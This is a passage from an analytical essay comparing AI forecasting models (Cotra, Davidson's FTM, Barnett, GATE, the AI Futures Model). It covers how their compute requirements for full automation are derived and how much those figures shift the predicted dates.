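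The average loss also weights every token equally, so the crucial step of a proof counts no more than a comma, and a model can lower its average by getting better at predicting web pages unrelated to science. A commenter on Barnett's post pointed out that the scaling law has no term for data quality. Barnett suggested correcting for the simplicity of internet text by, for example, adding 2 OOMs.

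Another objection is that important papers contain ideas that no earlier paper had, so a model that imitates existing papers might only rearrange what people already know. A participant in the discussion replied that GPT-3.5 could already write poems unlike any in its training data. This shows that imitation can produce something new, though writing an original poem is a much easier test than developing a new theory.

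The 1e35 estimate is therefore an upper limit on the compute for full automation only if the scaling law holds for another 11 OOMs, the slowdown stays constant, and writing like a scientist requires the ability to do science. The method is still good evidence against requirements near Cotra's evolution anchor of 1e41, since it reaches such figures only with long texts or very perceptive judges, but it can't distinguish well between 1e31 and 1e36.

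### The case for 1e36 FLOP or more

In 2023, Erdil expected training runs of 1e28 to 1e30 FLOP within five to ten years, but he didn't expect 1e30 to be enough for AI to replace people at most tasks. He predicted systems that were very good at some things and strangely bad at others, like GPT-4, which could write computer programs but reportedly couldn't play noughts and crosses. He thought AI in real jobs might lose track of long chains of reasoning or fail to judge which research was promising.

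Cotra was also concerned about how well models learn something new from their instructions. When GPT-3 translated a sentence after seeing two or three examples, it had already learned both languages in training and only had to recognise the task. GPT-4 could learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, but it was much worse at this than at programming. Cotra thought developers could partly make up for the weakness by having models write down what they learned and look it up later. She still expected the weakness to increase the scale or engineering required.

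Erdil agreed on a test that would move him substantially towards Kokotajlo's view. An AI system trained on platform and adventure games would have to play a first-person shooter, a type of game it had never seen, decently after about an hour. The test is useful because it measures the disputed skill directly. GPT-4's weaknesses showed that the requirement was above 2e25 FLOP, but not whether it was 1e30 or 1e36.

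**Long tasks.** Later evidence weakens the case for Cotra's long-horizon anchor. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts from the observation that the length of tasks AI can complete and the compute developers use for research and training have each grown at a constant rate. AI has thus been learning to do longer tasks as part of its general improvement. But these trends don't show how much compute a longer task needs, because algorithms were also improving over the same years. The pattern also may not hold for tasks lasting months.

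**Scarce feedback.** Many real tasks give far less feedback than predicting text, where a language model gets feedback on every token. The manager of a new product, for example, may wait a year to learn whether the plan worked. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organisations, which limits how fast it can improve. Cotra asks whether skills learned from games, programming and simulations might carry over instead.

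If Narayanan is right, forecasters should add the delay in years rather than in OOMs. Fast growth in effective compute shortens the time it takes to reach a higher requirement, but a company that needs two years to see the results of its decisions will need two years however fast compute grows. A forecaster who models this kind of delay as a higher compute requirement will therefore underestimate the delay when compute grows quickly.

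Barnett considered robotics a major reason for caution, because most of the world's labour has a physical component and robots in 2023 were unimpressive. Training them is hard partly because skills learned in simulation often fail in the real world. Robotics could raise the compute requirement, since Davidson's definition includes the mental control of movement. The time needed to build millions of robots is a separate delay.

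Under Chinchilla's scaling law, the number of training tokens grows roughly with the square root of compute. A run of 1e36 FLOP would need about 2e18 tokens, more than a million times as many as Chinchilla used, and a run of 1e31 would need about 6e15. Developers would have to generate most of that data or use other sources such as video. Better algorithms could reduce these amounts by letting developers reach 1e36 effective FLOP with far fewer physical operations. But if some essential skill is barely represented in any available data, models may never learn it from the same data, even with more compute.

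One commenter on the FTM suggested that developers might have to train a great many failed systems before finding a design that works. A million full-sized attempts would add 6 OOMs to the total compute. However, Davidson's requirement includes only the successful run. In his model, failed attempts would slow algorithmic progress but wouldn't change the requirement.

Long tasks and slow learning are therefore the best reasons for a requirement of 1e36, since both could make the training run itself larger. The other difficulties are real, but much of their effect is on how long it takes to build, test and deploy the systems.

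### Why 1e32 gave 2% and 1e31 gave 28%

Barnett's essay originally gave a 2% chance of transformative AI before 2030. A commenter pointed out that the FTM's low-requirement analysis gave about 28% for full automation by the same date. The two median compute requirements, 1e32 and 1e31, seemed too close to explain a fourteenfold difference.

Putting the estimates on the same basis moves the medians somewhat further apart. Barnett counted one 2023 FLOP as about two 2022 FLOP, so his central estimate was 2e32 in 2022 terms. He was also estimating the requirement for transformative AI rather than full automation. Adding Davidson's extra OOM for full automation raises the figure to 2e33, which is 2.3 OOMs above the low-requirement median. At the FTM's rate of about two years per OOM, that gap would delay the median date by four or five years.

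Differences in the assumed requirement still can't explain most of the disagreement. Raising the median by all 5 OOMs, to the 1e36 used in the high-requirement analysis, reduces the probability of full automation before 2030 from 28% to about 11%, which is far above Barnett's 2%.

Much of the remaining difference arose because the forecasts dated different events. Barnett dated transformative AI to the first year in which world output or energy use rose by more than 30%, or in which fewer than a billion people remained alive. The FTM dates full automation to when AI could readily do the work. Barnett also allowed three to nine months for the main training run, six to 12 months for further training and safety tests, and one to three years for deployment, and he added about four years to account for robots.

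His own requirement distribution gave perhaps a 15% chance that 1e29 FLOP would be enough. He accepted that somebody might train such a system in 2027, but he didn't expect the economy to change so soon. He estimated that all the world's AI chips in 2023 could run at most about 10 million systems with the computing power of a human brain, compared with a human labour force of about 3 billion. Other commenters replied that 10 million AI researchers could transform AI long before anybody had enough chips to replace every worker.

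Barnett's forecast also allowed for regulation, war and the possibility that his whole approach was wrong, while the FTM gave 28% on the assumption that none of these interfered. The commenter accepted that such delays could explain the difference between the median dates, but not Barnett's 2%. The commenter argued that there was surely at least a 20% chance of no serious delay, which would make the probability at least 5.6% (20% of 28%), and that doubt about the model should also have raised a probability as low as 2%.

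Barnett conceded that 3% to 6% would have been more reasonable. He changed the published forecast to 5% and later to 18%, although he said his underlying view had changed little. He had drawn the distribution with sliders that made it hard to show a very low probability before 2027 followed by a rapid rise. To keep the early years low, he had put too little probability on 2027 to 2035, so part of the dispute was about a curve that didn't quite match his view.

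*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* shows a similar disagreement. It replaced some of Epoch AI's inputs to the Direct Approach, including growth rates, with predictions from a forecasting tournament. With inputs from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the organisers asked the superforecasters for that probability directly, their answer was 3.75%. With the AI experts' inputs the model gave 65%, while the experts' direct answer was 16%. Most of these forecasters must have rejected the compute requirement, the model's structure or its assumption about what happens once the compute is available, but we can't tell which from this comparison.

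## 2025: Estimating the requirement from what AI already automates

Cotra based her requirement on brains and evolution, and Barnett based his on how well language models imitate people. At the time, AI could do only a tiny part of the economy's work. By late 2024, AI researchers were routinely using language models in their own jobs. In February 2025, a forecaster replaced the FTM's requirement with an estimate based on this partial automation, lowering it from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Together with faster growth in compute and algorithms, the lower requirement moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2028.

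The method measures upwards from existing systems:

requirement = effective compute of current AI × 10^(OOMs still to go)

To estimate how many more orders of magnitude of effective compute full automation requires, a forecaster has to know what share of tasks AI can already do and how quickly that share rises as effective compute grows.

### From 1e27 to 2e32

The forecaster first estimated the effective compute of the best models of late 2024. Meta had published the size of Llama 3.1 405B and the amount of text used to train it. Training a model of this type takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which gives roughly 3e25 physical FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency had tripled every year since 2022, this was equivalent to about 5e26 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the sizes of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the forecaster inferred them from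 the prices the companies charged, and estimated effective compute of about 1e27 FLOP for o1 and 5e26 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The forecaster used 1e27 for current AI. Using 5e26 instead would halve the requirement, a change of only 0.3 orders of magnitude.

They then guessed that these models could readily automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, within a plausible range of 1% to 10%.

The distance from there to 100% comes from the FTM. Davidson's best guess for the effective FLOP gap is 4 OOMs from 20% of tasks to all of them, and his schedule adds about 2 OOMs below that, from 1% to 20%. If AI could do 1% of tasks at 1e27 FLOP, full automation would therefore need 6 OOMs more, or 1e33. At 2.5%, AI has already covered some of the distance. On a logarithmic scale, 2.5% lies about 30% of the way from 1% to 20%, so it uses up 0.6 of the 2 OOMs and leaves 5.4:

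1e27 × 10^5.4 ≈ 2.5e32 FLOP

This is close to the forecaster's 2e32. The FTM's schedule would give about 5e32, because it fits the first 5% of tasks into a fourfold increase in compute. The forecaster thought a smoother relationship was more likely.

### Where the 2.5% comes from

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had compared models with people on research and engineering tasks. In July 2024 it found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed about as well as a fairly good researcher working for 30 minutes. In November, on a harder set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview matched people working for roughly four hours. Given more time, people improved much more than the models did. Epoch AI had also interviewed AI researchers. They disagreed about when AI would automate much of their work, but they expected it to automate software engineering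 first, well before the choice of hypotheses.

This evidence suggests that the share was above zero, but it isn't enough to calculate a percentage. A four-hour test leaves out most of what a researcher does in a year, and nobody had worked out how much of the job's value lies in tasks like those on RE-Bench.

As a check, the forecaster considered how much AI would be worth paying for. If a researcher earns $500,000 a year and AI can do 1% of the job by value, the employer should be willing to pay about $5,000 a year for it. The forecaster thought that figure was reasonable, and perhaps too low. But an employer might pay the same amount for a tool that slightly speeds up the whole job without automating any of it.

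In 2023, Davidson used sales to estimate the share of cognitive tasks that AI had automated across the whole economy. AI would have to add about $500 billion a year to world output to have automated 1% of these tasks, and estimates of the AI market were between $10 billion and $100 billion, so he put the share below 1%. Sales are also a weak guide, because they exclude tasks that AI could readily do but that no company has yet handed over, and because customers may pay much less than the work is worth.

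The 2.5% is also a share of AI research, while the requirement covers the whole economy. If research is easier to automate, as the FTM assumes, AI could do less than 2.5% of the economy's tasks in 2024. Halving the share to 1.25% raises the requirement to about 7e32. The forecaster argues that the distinction hardly affects the date, because in the FTM effective compute grows by another 6 or 7 OOMs within a year of AI fully automating its own research, which is more than enough to automate the remaining cognitive tasks.

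Davidson warned that the share would be hard to measure, partly because the set of tasks keeps changing. Suppose a researcher used to write two small test programs a week and now has AI write 20. The original two count as automated work. The other 18 may speed up the research considerably, but they aren't among the tasks people did in the base year.

### Which guess matters more

The table repeats the calculation with other shares and gaps. The starting point is always 1e27 FLOP, and a third of each gap lies between 1% and 20% of tasks, as in the forecaster's version.

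| Share of tasks automatable in late 2024 | 4.5 OOMs from 1% to 100% | 6 OOMs | 8 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 2e32 FLOP | 8e33 FLOP | 2e36 FLOP |
| 1% | 3e31 FLOP | 1e33 FLOP | 1e35 FLOP |
| 2.5% | 1e31 FLOP | 2e32 FLOP | 2e34 FLOP |
| 10% | 2e30 FLOP | 3e31 FLOP | 9e32 FLOP |
| 15% | 1e30 FLOP | 2e31 FLOP | 4e32 FLOP |

The guess about the gap matters more than the guess about the share. With a gap of 6 OOMs, raising the share from 1% to 10% lowers the requirement by 1.5 OOMs, and raising it from 0.25% to 15% lowers it by 2.7. With the share at 2.5%, widening the gap from 4.5 to 8 OOMs raises the requirement by 3.1, and those gaps cover only the middle of the plausible range. Davidson allowed 1 to 8 OOMs between 20% and 100%, which in this calculation means 1.5 to 12 OOMs from 1% to 100%. The requirement could then be anywhere from 2e28 to 6e37 FLOP.

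The forecaster counts it as an advantage that the answer doesn't depend much on the share, since the share is so uncertain. But this also means that evidence about current AI contributes little to the answer. It accounts for 0.6 of the 6 OOMs, and the other 5.4 come from an assumption made in 2023.

Still, the evidence conflicts with the FTM's original settings, in which AI can't do its first tasks until 1e30 FLOP. The forecaster estimates that AI was already doing some tasks at 1e27. To fit this estimate, the forecaster moved the whole schedule down and kept its width, which lowers the requirement to 2e32. One could instead leave the requirement at 1e36 and stretch the schedule, so that only the easier tasks need less compute. Going from 2.5% of tasks at 1e27 to 100% at 1e36 implies a gap of 10 OOMs from 1% to 100%, of which 6.7 lie above 20%. That is within Davidson's range.

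The two readings imply different dates, but both are earlier than the original forecast, because a wider gap brings full automation forward even if the requirement stays fixed. A forecaster who prefers the lower requirement needs a reason to think the hardest tasks are easier than Davidson assumed, and AI's early success at writing code isn't enough by itself.

Measuring the automated share of tasks the same way every year could show which schedule fits better. Going from 2.5% to 10% of tasks takes 0.9 OOMs of effective compute on the 6-OOM schedule and 1.5 on the 10-OOM schedule. Yearly measurements would test the lower part of the schedule, but the difficulty of the last tasks would remain an extrapolation until AI got much closer to automating them.

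### Faster growth and a lower requirement

The forecaster also updated the growth of effective compute, from about 2.5x a year in the original FTM to the 12x that Epoch AI's data suggested. Changing one thing at a time shows how much each contributes:

| Settings | Full automation in the FTM |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

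(The starting date of 2040 comes from the interactive version of the model. Davidson's best-guess run gave 2044. The difference may come from letting AI think for longer in place of extra training, which he estimated would save about five years.)

Lowering the requirement moves the forecast eight years earlier if growth is slow and six years earlier if it is fast. Faster growth moves the forecast more than five years earlier with the old requirement but less than four with the new one. The forecaster credits faster growth with about half of the total change, which is right if the growth change is applied first. If the requirement is changed first, faster growth contributes only about a third. The forecaster acknowledges that the change to the requirement is the more debatable of the two.

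Nearly fivefold faster growth changes the forecast by only five years, partly because the FTM never lets the largest training run use more than 10% of the world's computing. The forecaster raised the growth in the run's share of chips to 2.5x a year but did not speed up chip production. The run therefore reaches the 10% limit sooner, and after that it can grow only as fast as the supply and quality of chips allow.

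For algorithms, the forecaster kept Davidson's returns to software research at 1.25 and assumed that research input grows 2.4x a year, a rate chosen to match the roughly 3x yearly efficiency gain in Epoch AI's data (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). Returns of 2.5, the value Kokotajlo preferred, would fit the same data with input growing 1.55x a year. Once AI starts doing the research and the input grows much faster, each doubling of input would yield 2.5 doublings of efficiency under Kokotajlo's value but only 1.25 under Davidson's, so the update's choice is fairly cautious.

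In the original run, AI automates 20% of tasks in 2036 and takes about four years to reach 100%. In the updated run, it reaches 20% in 2026 and takes two to three years to reach 100%. Effective compute in the updated run grows by about 10 orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation, with roughly three quarters of that growth coming after full automation. This later growth is probably too fast, because the simulated companies seem to train a new system as soon as they find a better algorithm, while real training runs take months.

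### Three scenarios

The forecaster built three scenarios in a spreadsheet to show a range of dates, and gives the compute requirement for the central and conservative ones. The figure for the aggressive scenario comes from the table above.

| | Aggressive | Central | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks automatable in 2024 | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Gap from 1% to 100% of tasks | 4.5 OOMs | 6 OOMs | 8 OOMs |
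| Requirement | About 2e30 FLOP | 2e32 FLOP | 1e35 FLOP |
| Growth of physical compute | No slowdown | Slows from 4x to 2.5x a year by about 2029 | Slows from 4x to 1.5x a year by the early 2030s |
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | 3x a year | About 3x a year, slowing later | 1.5x a year |
| Full automation | End of 2026 | 2027 to 2028 | 2035 to 2036 |

Compute growth slows in the central scenario because of cost. If current trends continued past 2030, each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for training and about as much again to serve customers. The forecaster doubted that companies would spend that much unless full automation looked very near.

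The forecaster's mean date is 2030, roughly the average of the three scenarios. The forecaster assigns no probabilities to the scenarios, and the earliest and latest each shift every uncertain input in one direction. The range from 2026 to 2036 is therefore harder to interpret than the percentiles from Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis.

The spreadsheet also leaves out most of the FTM's distinctive features. AI's contribution to research has no effect until about a year before full automation, when the forecaster adds a large jump by hand. This simplification makes little difference in the central scenario. Without help from AI, the largest run would reach about 5e31 FLOP in 2029, less than an OOM short of the requirement, so the jump saves only a year or two.

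The conservative scenario depends much more on the jump. Physical compute grows by only 3 OOMs between GPT-4 and 2035, and 11 years of algorithmic progress at 1.5x a year add about 2 more. Starting from 1e27, that gives roughly 1e32 FLOP in 2035, still 3 OOMs below the requirement of 1e35. The forecaster assumes that AI-driven research closes this gap in about a year. Without that speedup, the scenario's slow growth rates wouldn't meet the requirement until the 2040s. A forecaster who doubts that AI will speed up research so abruptly should therefore treat 2035 as much too early for this scenario.

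### The predictions for 2025 and 2026

The forecaster described what the world would look like at the end of each year, so readers can already check some of the forecast.

For the end of 2025, the central scenario had AI automating about 10% of AI research, and the aggressive one more than a third. Nobody measured the share, but other evidence from that year fits the central scenario better. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged that the length of software tasks AI could complete was growing on trend or somewhat faster, which counts against the sharp slowdown in the conservative scenario. It also found no particular reason to expect qualitatively faster progress over the following two years. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) counts against the aggressive scenario. It put the full automation of coding three to five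 years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected less acceleration of AI research before that point.

A more specific prediction was that Anthropic would probably reach AI Safety Level 3, its category for models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. In May 2025, Anthropic applied that level's safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed them.

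In the central scenario for 2026, AI can automate at least 20% of AI research. This is plausible, but no one has measured it yet. *AI 155 Welcome to Recursive Self Improvement* endorses the writer Dean Ball's view that AI has already begun to improve itself, but that could be true with 5% of AI research automated as well as with 20%.

The forecaster also expected that in 2026 consumer products would fall further behind the best systems, and that some industries would make mass layoffs because of AI unless public opposition slowed them. Both predictions are hard to score because the forecaster gave no figure for the layoffs and outsiders can't fully see what companies keep for internal use.

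In the central scenario, the leading models of 2027 are trained in data centres costing about $10 billion, but the forecaster later agreed that the real data centres would very likely cost more. One reason is that a single training run may use only a small share of a company's computing. GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train, by Epoch AI's estimate, while OpenAI spent $7 billion on compute in 2024.

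The aggressive scenario's main prediction, full automation by the end of 2026, had not come true by early December. In the November test described earlier, none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. In its delayed second-quarter update for 2026, the AI Futures Project was still forecasting when AI would automate coding, which is only one part of full automation.

In the same scenario, AI does most of the research behind some papers in mathematics and computer science soon after 2025. If AI can do that while still falling short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, the gap between the easiest and hardest tasks is probably wide, whereas the aggressive scenario is based on a narrow one.

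The failed 2026 date is only weak evidence against a low requirement. If effective compute grew by 12x a year from 1e27 in late 2024, it reached about 1.4e29 two years later. That is more than an OOM short of a 2e30 requirement, and on the aggressive schedule AI could do only about half of all tasks at that point. The aggressive scenario reached 100% in 2026 by assuming that AI would speed up its own research enough to close the remaining gap within the year. The central scenario's requirement of 2e32 is about 3.2 OOMs above 1.4e29, which would take nearly three more years at 12x a year. Full automation by the end of 2028 would therefore also require AI to speed up the research.

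## 2025: The GATE and AI Futures models

A month after that forecaster lowered the requirement to 2e32 FLOP, Epoch AI published *GATE* (2025), a model with a default requirement of about 3e36 FLOP. GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates how AI investment, automation and economic growth affect one another. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, published models in April and December 2025 that start from the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, instead of basing the requirement on the brain.

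### How GATE uses the requirement

At the start of a GATE simulation, AI and other software can already do 10% of all tasks. This is more than the 2.5% of AI research tasks in the previous section because it includes decades of ordinary computing. The share stays at 10% until effective compute passes a threshold. It then rises by the same amount with each OOM, and reaches 100% at the requirement:

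share of tasks = 10% + 90% × (OOMs above the threshold / OOMs from threshold to requirement)

Users set the threshold indirectly, by choosing the fraction of the gap between the largest training run of early 2025, about 5e25 FLOP, and the requirement over which automation occurs. The default is 55%. With a requirement of 3e36 FLOP, the gap is 10.8 OOMs, so automation occurs over the last 5.9, and each of those OOMs adds about 15 percentage points of automation.

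Epoch AI admits that the evidence for 55% is weak. Several studies suggested that AI might automate a good deal of work within a decade, and a decade of growth at the current pace would add about five orders of magnitude to the compute used in the largest training run. That puts the start of new automation near 4e30 FLOP.

The gap is a fraction of the distance, so it widens whenever the requirement rises. The table shows the formula's results for the default and for both ends of Epoch AI's range.

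| Requirement | Share starts to rise | 30% of tasks | OOMs from threshold to requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 FLOP | 1e29 FLOP | 8e29 FLOP | 4.0 |
| 3e36 FLOP (default) | 4e30 FLOP | 8e31 FLOP | 5.9 |
| 1e41 FLOP | 4e32 FLOP | 3e34 FLOP | 8.4 |

Raising the compute requirement for full automation by 8 OOMs, from 1e33 to 1e41, raises the requirement for 30% automation by only 4.6 OOMs. Early automation is therefore less sensitive to the assumption than full automation is. As in the FTM, changing the assumption about the hardest tasks also changes the compute required for the easiest ones.

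### Where the default comes from

Epoch AI describes the default of 3e36 as a rough central estimate from Cotra's 2020 report, and takes the range of 1e33 to 1e41 from her distribution. But 3e36 is well above the middle of her mixture, which lies between about 1e34 and 1e35. Davidson's 1e36 was also above the middle, but it included the extra order of magnitude he added for full automation.

GATE's later base year raises the default further. Cotra estimated the compute needed with 2020 algorithms, while GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year from 2020 to 2025, GATE's 3e36 is equivalent to about 8e38 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or about 1e37 at the slower pace Davidson assumed in 2023. A requirement taken from Cotra should therefore have been lowered by 0.6 to 2.4 OOMs to account for progress since her report.

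GATE's compute requirement also covers physical work, although Cotra's target was a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can. Epoch AI says GATE ignores bottlenecks such as the need for robots. A forecaster interested only in cognitive tasks therefore has another reason to consider a lower requirement.

Davidson's low-requirement median of 1e31 and the February forecaster's 2e32 are both below 1e33, the bottom of GATE's recommended range, so testing either estimate in GATE requires going outside that range. Converting them to 2025 algorithms would lower them further.

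Two other settings affect how much training compute the requirement implies. The first is extra thinking time, which the FTM's reviewer wanted in the main forecast and GATE includes by default. Developers can use up to 100,000 times as much compute to run a system, and every 2 OOMs of this extra compute replace 1 OOM of training compute. This reduces the training compute needed by up to 2.5 OOMs, so a training run of 1e34 FLOP can meet a requirement of 3e36 FLOP.

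Using more runtime compute to make up for a smaller training run becomes useful for the hardest tasks only after available compute has grown enormously. GATE assumes that an AI worker on these tasks normally needs 1e24 FLOP a year. If the training run falls 2.5 OOMs short, the same worker needs 1e29 FLOP a year, which is ten times all the compute GATE assumes was available for running AI in 2025.

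The second setting caps algorithmic efficiency, by default at 10,000 times its 2025 level. Progress slows as efficiency rises toward the cap. At 100 times the 2025 level, halfway to the cap in orders of magnitude, the same research effort produces half the growth it would without a cap. Even with the maximum gain from algorithms and thinking time, meeting the default requirement takes at least 1e30 physical FLOP of training. Meeting a requirement of 1e41 takes about 3e34, so a forecaster who raises the requirement soon has to rely on more and better chips.

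### Investors who see automation coming

In the FTM, investment speeds up only after AI can do 6% of cognitive tasks. *GATE* (2025) instead assumes a single planner who knows from the start how much compute automation will take. Each year, the planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary equipment, AI chips and research to give households the most benefit over time. Benefits count for about 5% less with each year of delay.

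The planner starts spending on AI long before it produces much, because full automation would eventually be so valuable. People earn about $50 trillion a year for their work, and full automation would let AI do all of it. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both worked on GATE, report that the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025 in the default simulation, or 24% of world output. Epoch AI estimates that actual spending in 2024 was about $200 billion.

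An increase from $200 billion to $25 trillion is 2.1 OOMs. Compute would not immediately grow by that much, because chips in GATE become much more expensive when production expands quickly. But the increase helps explain why GATE gives an early date despite its high compute requirement. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's account of its own model, GATE's median settings lead to AGI in 2034. Davidson's best-guess run, with a requirement of 1e36, reached full automation in 2044.

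GATE also starts from more advanced AI than the FTM did, so spending can't explain the whole difference. But nobody invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, so a date that depends on such investment is probably too early given the compute requirement GATE assumes.

### What changes with the requirement

According to the technical paper, a lower requirement or a narrower gap can let AI take over a large share of tasks quickly once it passes the threshold, while a wider gap makes automation more gradual. Epoch AI lists the requirement and the gap among the settings that matter most, along with the returns to hardware and software research. But it leaves a sensitivity analysis for later, so the documentation has no figure comparable to Davidson's 9.6-year difference in the median date.

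Potlogea and Ho found that economic growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, though growth above 30% a year takes closer to 50% to 70% of tasks. The compute needed to automate 30% of tasks moves by little more than half as many OOMs as the requirement for full automation, so the start of very fast growth should be less sensitive to that requirement than the date of full automation is.

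In GATE's default simulation, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Adding obstacles to investment and to workers changing jobs slows growth, but it still reaches 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho recommend GATE for its qualitative lessons and don't treat its figures as forecasts.

Foresight can make the requirement more or less important, depending on how investors respond to a distant goal. In the simple example below, effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year with heavy investment and by 0.5 without it. The requirement is either 5 or 10 OOMs away.

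| When heavy investment starts | 5 OOMs away | 10 OOMs away | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When 4 OOMs remain | 6 years | 16 years | 10 years |
| Immediately in both cases | 5 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| Immediately only for the nearer goal | 5 years | 16 years | 11 years |

Foresight halves the effect of the compute requirement if investors start early whether the requirement is high or low, but slightly increases it if a distant goal discourages them. Discounting gives investors some reason to wait. At 5% a year, a benefit 30 years away is worth about 22% of the same benefit today, while one ten years away is worth about 61%. But in GATE, partial automation starts to pay long before AI can do everything, so early investment is worthwhile even if the requirement is high.

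GATE's default simulation sets the compute requirement for full automation nearly 11 orders of magnitude above the largest training run, yet the planner still immediately invests about a quarter of world output in AI. The planner's foresight therefore probably weakens the requirement's effect across much of GATE's range.

### Investors who are unsure

Real investors don't know the requirement. GATE has an optional setting for doubt, but it covers a different question, which is whether AI will ever be able to do all tasks. In Epoch AI's example, investors start with a 50% chance that AI can do at most half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it can do at most 80%, and a 20% chance that it can do everything. Once AI passes the halfway point, they rule out the first possibility and divide its 50% equally between the other two, which leaves 55% and 45%. (The formula in the technical paper would instead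 keep the two in proportion, giving 60% and 40%.)

Under each of these beliefs, automation follows the same path until it stops. The planner can doubt that full automation is possible, but can't be uncertain about whether it takes 1e33 or 1e41 FLOP. The paper's reason is that the planner would soon see that any other path was wrong. This is true in GATE, where the planner knows exactly what share of tasks AI can do and that share rises linearly. In reality, nobody has measured the share well, and it may not rise linearly.

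Potlogea and Ho assumed that investors see a 50% chance of automation stopping at 30% of tasks, and that companies keep only part of the benefit of their research. Together, these assumptions cut initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. The research assumption alone had barely changed investment, so most of the fall came from investors' doubt about full automation. If investors are also unsure how much compute full automation requires, they may invest less than the default planner. Compute would then grow more slowly, and each extra OOM would take longer.

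### Criticism of GATE

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, reviewed GATE for Epoch AI in *Comments from Ryan*. He thought its treatment of the most important questions about takeoff was "fatal", because it amounted to ignoring AI that is faster or more capable than people. He wanted to know how AI's value as a researcher grows with training compute, and whether advanced AI could build chip factories much faster. GATE's most aggressive preset, meant to represent the 95th percentile, produced a much slower takeoff than his median forecast.

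In the FTM, a lower compute requirement lets AI take over research tasks sooner, which speeds up the remaining progress toward full automation. In GATE, research depends on how much money the planner spends on it, so AI speeds it up mainly by making the world richer. If Greenblatt's criticism is right, GATE leaves out one of the main ways in which a lower requirement shortens takeoff. He spent only about three hours on the review and skipped some sections, but the paper confirms that GATE doesn't model AI's effect on research in general.

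Sceptics made the opposite complaint, telling Epoch AI that GATE leaves out the slow adoption of new technology and the robots needed for manual work. According to the technical paper, a single measure of effective compute also can't distinguish a method that reduces the compute needed for existing abilities from one that makes new abilities possible. The thresholds for automation could therefore come earlier or later than the formula suggests, even if the requirement is right for today's methods.

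### From the brain to the length of a task

Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each used the brain's computing speed to predict AGI in the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project thinks such predictions have held up surprisingly well, but by 2025 it believed that AI's results on tests were better evidence of the compute required.

The test it chose comes from METR, which times skilled people on programming tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI. If a model succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take people an hour, its 80% time horizon is one hour. The AI Futures Model uses these results as follows:

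1. Fit a curve showing how the time horizon has grown with effective compute.
2. Choose the time horizon that an "Automated Coder" would need. This is AI that could replace all the human programmers at a company trying to build AGI.
3. Read from the curve how much effective compute gives that time horizon.
4. Simulate when developers will have that much, allowing for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI's help with research.

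The model therefore still has a compute requirement, but calculates it from a task length. This requirement is for automating programming, which is a smaller goal than full automation. Later stages estimate how long AI takes to match the best researchers at choosing experiments, and to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group calls the link between research ability and general ability very rough.

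In December 2025, the model's median date for an Automated Coder was 2029 with Kokotajlo's settings and late 2030 with those of his colleague Eli Lifland. Both then moved their personal forecasts later, Kokotajlo to 2030 and Lifland to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes. Lifland also expected a shortage of training data to slow progress. He gave a 10% chance of a date by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of one after 2085.

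### How much the task length matters

Kokotajlo asked whether a time horizon of one month would be enough for an Automated Coder, or whether it would need a time horizon of 100 years. The table shows how much the answer matters if the time horizon starts at one hour and doubles at a constant rate. It counts a year as 2,000 working hours.

| Time horizon needed | Doublings | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
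|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7.4 | 2.5 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 year | 11.0 | 3.7 years | 5.0 years |
| 3 years | 12.6 | 4.2 years | 5.8 years |
| 100 years | 17.6 | 5.9 years | 8.1 years |

Raising the task-length threshold from one month to 100 years delays the forecast date by 3.4 to 4.7 years. If effective compute grows 12x a year over that period, the delay corresponds to 3.7 to 5.1 OOMs of growth, close to the 5 OOMs between Davidson's two medians. The choice of task length can therefore affect the forecast about as much as the choice between his high and low requirements.

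The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve. The AI Futures Project expects each doubling of the time horizon to take less effective compute than the last, because AI that can do tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, AI reaches a one-month time horizon after 22 months and a 100-year one after 34. The choice between these two thresholds then changes the forecast by only one year, but the forecaster has to justify the 10% figure.

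When Kokotajlo made the doubling time constant in the full model and left his other settings unchanged, the date for an Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, to match recent progress, the date became 2030. He warned that a different curve might also require a different threshold, because it changes what a long time horizon means.

### The 2026 updates

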